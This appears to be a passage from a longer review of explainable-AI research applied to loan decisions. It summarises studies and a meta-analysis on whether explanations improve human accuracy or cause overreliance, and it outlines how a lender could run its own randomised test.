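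To support the proposal, Stewart reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 out of 109, while those without such evidence won 1 out of 11. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no such evidence lost. Stewart acknowledges that selection almost certainly explains part of the difference, since challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and weak cases may never reach court. In addition, only one person classified the cases, and two of the paper's tables give different numbers of failed challenges.

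The cases involved many kinds of evidence, so they don't show whether 50 queries would help. A lender could find out by offering queries to a random half of its refused applicants. It could then compare how many refusals it reversed in each half and how well those borrowers repaid.

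## Measuring whether explanations help people

It takes an experiment to find out whether loan officers who see SHAP values next to each score understand the model better, make better decisions, or just feel more confident in whatever the model recommends.

### What researchers measure

| Outcome | Task for a loan officer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Say whether the model would approve an application | Share of correct predictions |
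| Noticing errors | Say whether the model's recommendation is right | Share of wrong recommendations spotted |
| Deciding better | Decide on the loan after seeing the recommendation | Share of correct decisions |
| Trusting the model | Rate the model, or choose whether to follow it | Average rating, or share of advice followed |

Researchers call the first task simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they predict the output for a changed version of an input. In some studies, they instead change the input themselves to try to get a different output.

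Trust ratings are the weakest of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that ratings don't show whether people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. For example, someone may give a model a high trust rating just because it tends to agree with them.

### Why some participants should see only the prediction

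Suppose loan officers decide 70% of cases correctly on their own and 80% when they see the model's recommendation with an explanation. The recommendation alone could account for the whole gain. If officers who see the recommendation without the explanation get 79% right, the explanation added only one percentage point.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a further problem with earlier studies. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time, so leaving people out would have improved accuracy the most.

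The researchers chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the prediction and confidence on any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers had written the explanations by hand.

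### A meta-analysis of 27 articles

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured the share of correct decisions on classification tasks. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

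| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI support against no support (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained AI support (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
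| The same, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit of explained support therefore comes from the prediction. The part due to the explanation is small, and may be smaller than 0.09, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Typical weaknesses were a poor description of how people were assigned to groups and the removal of participants after assignment. Only four studies had a high risk of bias, but without them the effect falls to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15 that includes zero. (Haag calls the figure for "some concerns" statistically significant, although its printed interval also includes zero.)

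The differences between explanation types were not significant. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but this is too strong, because the interval for counterfactuals includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. The studies also used different tasks, and the best format may depend on the task. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people used weights, if-then rules or both to predict a model's outputs. Weights helped most on a wine task, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most on a mushroom classification task, where the effects were not linear.

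### Early experiments that compared methods directly

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. Half of the cases were ones the model got wrong, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

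Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchors, a prototype model, step-by-step paths to a counterfactual, and a combination of all four, on film reviews and on census records about income. LIME raised students' accuracy on the census records by 11 points, from about 71%. The prototype model raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points, from about 63%. No other gain was significant, and with 20 comparisons one would expect about one significant result by chance. Some of the improvement could also have come from studying the examples twice, since no group repeated the test without explanations. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how well they did.

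*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet with the prototype models ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds. Its 19 small studies, some of them on everyday objects, involved 950 online workers in total. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

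| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice out of four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Grad-CAM looks best in the last column, but when the model was wrong, participants with Grad-CAM maps chose the correct species only 26.4% of the time. They picked out the model's prediction in 53.6% of those cases. The maps evidently helped people identify the model's prediction, but not judge whether it was correct.

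Kim and colleagues attribute participants' acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. They left out a group without explanations because its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions, so the study can't show how much of the acceptance the explanations caused. They also greatly simplified the prototype explanations after the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

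### Point and interval counterfactuals

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, while an ordinary (point) counterfactual gives a single value. Any combination of values within the ranges has the desired result. For the loan applicant, an income of 1.2 to 1.4 with a debt of 0.5 to 0.7 is one such set of ranges, because even the worst combination scores 6.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two kinds with SHAP values and with no explanation. They randomly assigned 236 online workers to the four conditions and had them estimate Dutch house prices in three rounds:

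1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own.

In the first round, only the group with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The improvement was 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for point counterfactuals and 0.10 for SHAP. In the second round, no group did significantly better than another at estimating either figure. In the third, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

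Röber and colleagues say the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations", but they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation. Intervals beat no explanation, but their lead over point counterfactuals was only 0.04 standard deviations and could easily be chance. The third round measures how much people relied on the model, not whether they were right to. People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgement, so using the model more was probably sensible here. The researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so they can't say whether the interval group would have followed a bad model.

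### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and explanations can cause it by giving people reasons to believe that advice. It can increase without changing overall accuracy. Suppose 80% of a lending model's recommendations are right. Without explanations, loan officers accept 85% of the right ones and reject 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and reject 30%. Both groups decide 78% of cases correctly. If the model later deteriorates until only 60% of its recommendations are right, and these rates stay the same, officers without explanations will be right 71% of the time and officers with explanations 66%.

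Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's top choice made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

Explanations in fluent prose have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student passed a course. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model, and three quarters also saw its written reasons, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons didn't significantly change accuracy in any style, but they made people follow the model more often, whether it was right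 or wrong.

When a model is usually right, people who follow it more often can appear to have better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75% of trials. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of trials in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 63.9%. But participants had become more likely to follow the advice, not better at telling good advice from bad. At that accuracy, someone who followed 70% of the advice at random would score 60%, and someone who followed 80% at random would score 65%.

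Raees and Papangelis list some measures that reduced inappropriate reliance, such as getting a second opinion or making people think before they accept the advice. In the studies they reviewed, explanations based on features or examples generally had no effect.

### The missing auditors

None of the experiments in this section tested trained auditors looking for faults. The studies of planted faults come closer, but they mostly asked people whether they would recommend a model. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI system. People in the beer and book experiments spent about 17 seconds on each review, whereas an auditor may spend days on one model, compare hundreds of explanations, and query the model whenever something looks odd.

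Haag's small average effect is therefore weak evidence about auditing. The meta-analysis also left out studies in which people predicted the model's output, and studies that gave explanations only after a task to help people learn. It has no separate category for influence functions, and it measured accuracy but not speed, confidence or long-term learning. It also doesn't show whether an explanation helps a rejected applicant.

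### Designing a small test

A lender that wants to know whether SHAP values help its loan officers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the outcome that matches the intended use. For officers, this is the share of correct decisions. For auditors, it would be the number of planted faults found and the number of false alarms. For applicants, it could be whether they can name a change that would win approval.
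2. Assign officers to two groups at random. Both see the model's recommendation and confidence, and only one sees the SHAP values.
3. Use cases with known answers, including plenty that the model gets wrong. Past loans are the obvious source, but the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
4. Have officers record a decision before they see the recommendation and another afterwards.
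5. Before starting, write down the analysis, the rules for excluding data and the result that would justify using the explanations.

The fourth step provides the data for two measures. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which officers switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which officers kept the right answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. A good explanation raises at least one of these without lowering the other. Cases where the officer and the model agreed from the start don't count, because they don't show whether the officer relied on the model.

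A small test can detect only large effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.09 at the 5% significance level, the lender would need about 1,900 officers in each group. With 20 in each group, the smallest effect it could detect with the same probability is about 0.9. Giving each officer more cases measures that officer's accuracy more precisely, but 40 decisions by one person are not equivalent to one decision each by 40 people. If the small test finds no difference, a large benefit is unlikely, but the explanations may still have a smaller effect.

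If officers report their confidence, a third group could see a placebo text of the same length with no useful information. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tried this with language models instead of people in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). Prose versions of SHAP values didn't make the models more accurate at any of five tasks, and both these explanations and the placebo increased the models' confidence.

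Language models can also stand in for people in a pilot. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had one language model predict another's answers with and without explanations, and scored the explanations by the difference in accuracy. Such a pilot can reveal a confusing format, but not how a busy loan officer will react. Testing real people can be cheap. Kim and colleagues paid 50 people $12 an hour in one of their Grad-CAM studies, which cost $70, though a lender would pay more for its own officers' time.
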